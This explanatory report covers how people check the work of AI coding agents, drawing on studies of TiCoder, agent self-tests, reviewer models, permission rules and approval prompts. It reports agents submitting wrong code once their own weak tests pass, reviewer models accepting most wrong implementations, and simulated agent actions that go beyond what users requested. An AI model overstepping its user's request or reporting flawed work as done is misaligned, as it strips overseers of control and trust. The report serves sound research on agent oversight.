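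Tests appear to help people judge AI-written code. TiCoder, a research tool, proposes tests for the user to approve or reject. For example, a user who asks for the elements shared by two lists might reject a test whose result contains the same element twice, and the tool then discards versions of the code that return such repeats. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with the tool as without it. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), which describes the user study, also reports less mental effort and no significant difference in time. The study was small, and participants reviewed tests proposed by the AI rather than writing their own beforehand.

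Cuadron and Gupta show why an agent's own tests are not enough. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Having another model review the code didn't solve the problem. Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of correct ones. The general warning in the table also led to good work being rejected.

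An independent check was more useful. When hidden tests found a mistake, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix it. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, though agents also broke working features in more chains. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

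Users should run such tests before giving the agent more work, because the same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the agent built on an undetected mistake than when it started from the developers' own code. False alarms did little harm. When the researchers told two of the models that correct work was wrong, the work still passed its tests after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Wrongly rejecting a change can therefore take up much less than an hour if the user asks the agent to look again instead of redoing the work.

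Tests take time to write, but they can be reused. If a test takes 20 minutes to write and catches 40% of serious errors, it saves 3.6 minutes per discount fix with the newer model. After six fixes, it has saved more time than it took to write. Its main limitation is that it covers only the cases its author thought of, so the $70 test will not reveal that the agent has broken refunds.

### Checking in proportion to the possible loss

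The checking rule calls for more checking when more is at stake. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) already adjusted their oversight to the risk and importance of the task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes building this adjustment into the software. An agent could browse websites without approval and leave a log, but it would need approval to transfer money or delete files.

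In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this idea with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, and another relied on automated review. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask first or was forbidden to act.

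The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. More unrequested actions also went through, about 60% compared with about 40% when people approved every action. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", but they then approved most of the unrequested actions themselves. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful with those that remained. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear.

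Automated review of an agent's actions spares users most approval prompts, but it requires them to trust the reviewer. They then need to know how often the reviewer misses a harmful action.

People also have to recognise a serious action before they can check it more closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes approval prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts make clear an action's consequences and whether the user can undo it. Otherwise, people may approve a dangerous command out of habit as readily as a harmless one.

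Users can also reduce the possible loss so that they need to check less. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Similarly, the shop could release each discount fix to a small share of customers first. If catching an error beforehand then saved 60 minutes instead of 300, the ten-minute check would be worthwhile only at an error rate above 28%, and the developer could skip it even with the older model. This works only if somebody notices the error during the trial. Customers will complain about being overcharged, but probably not about being undercharged.
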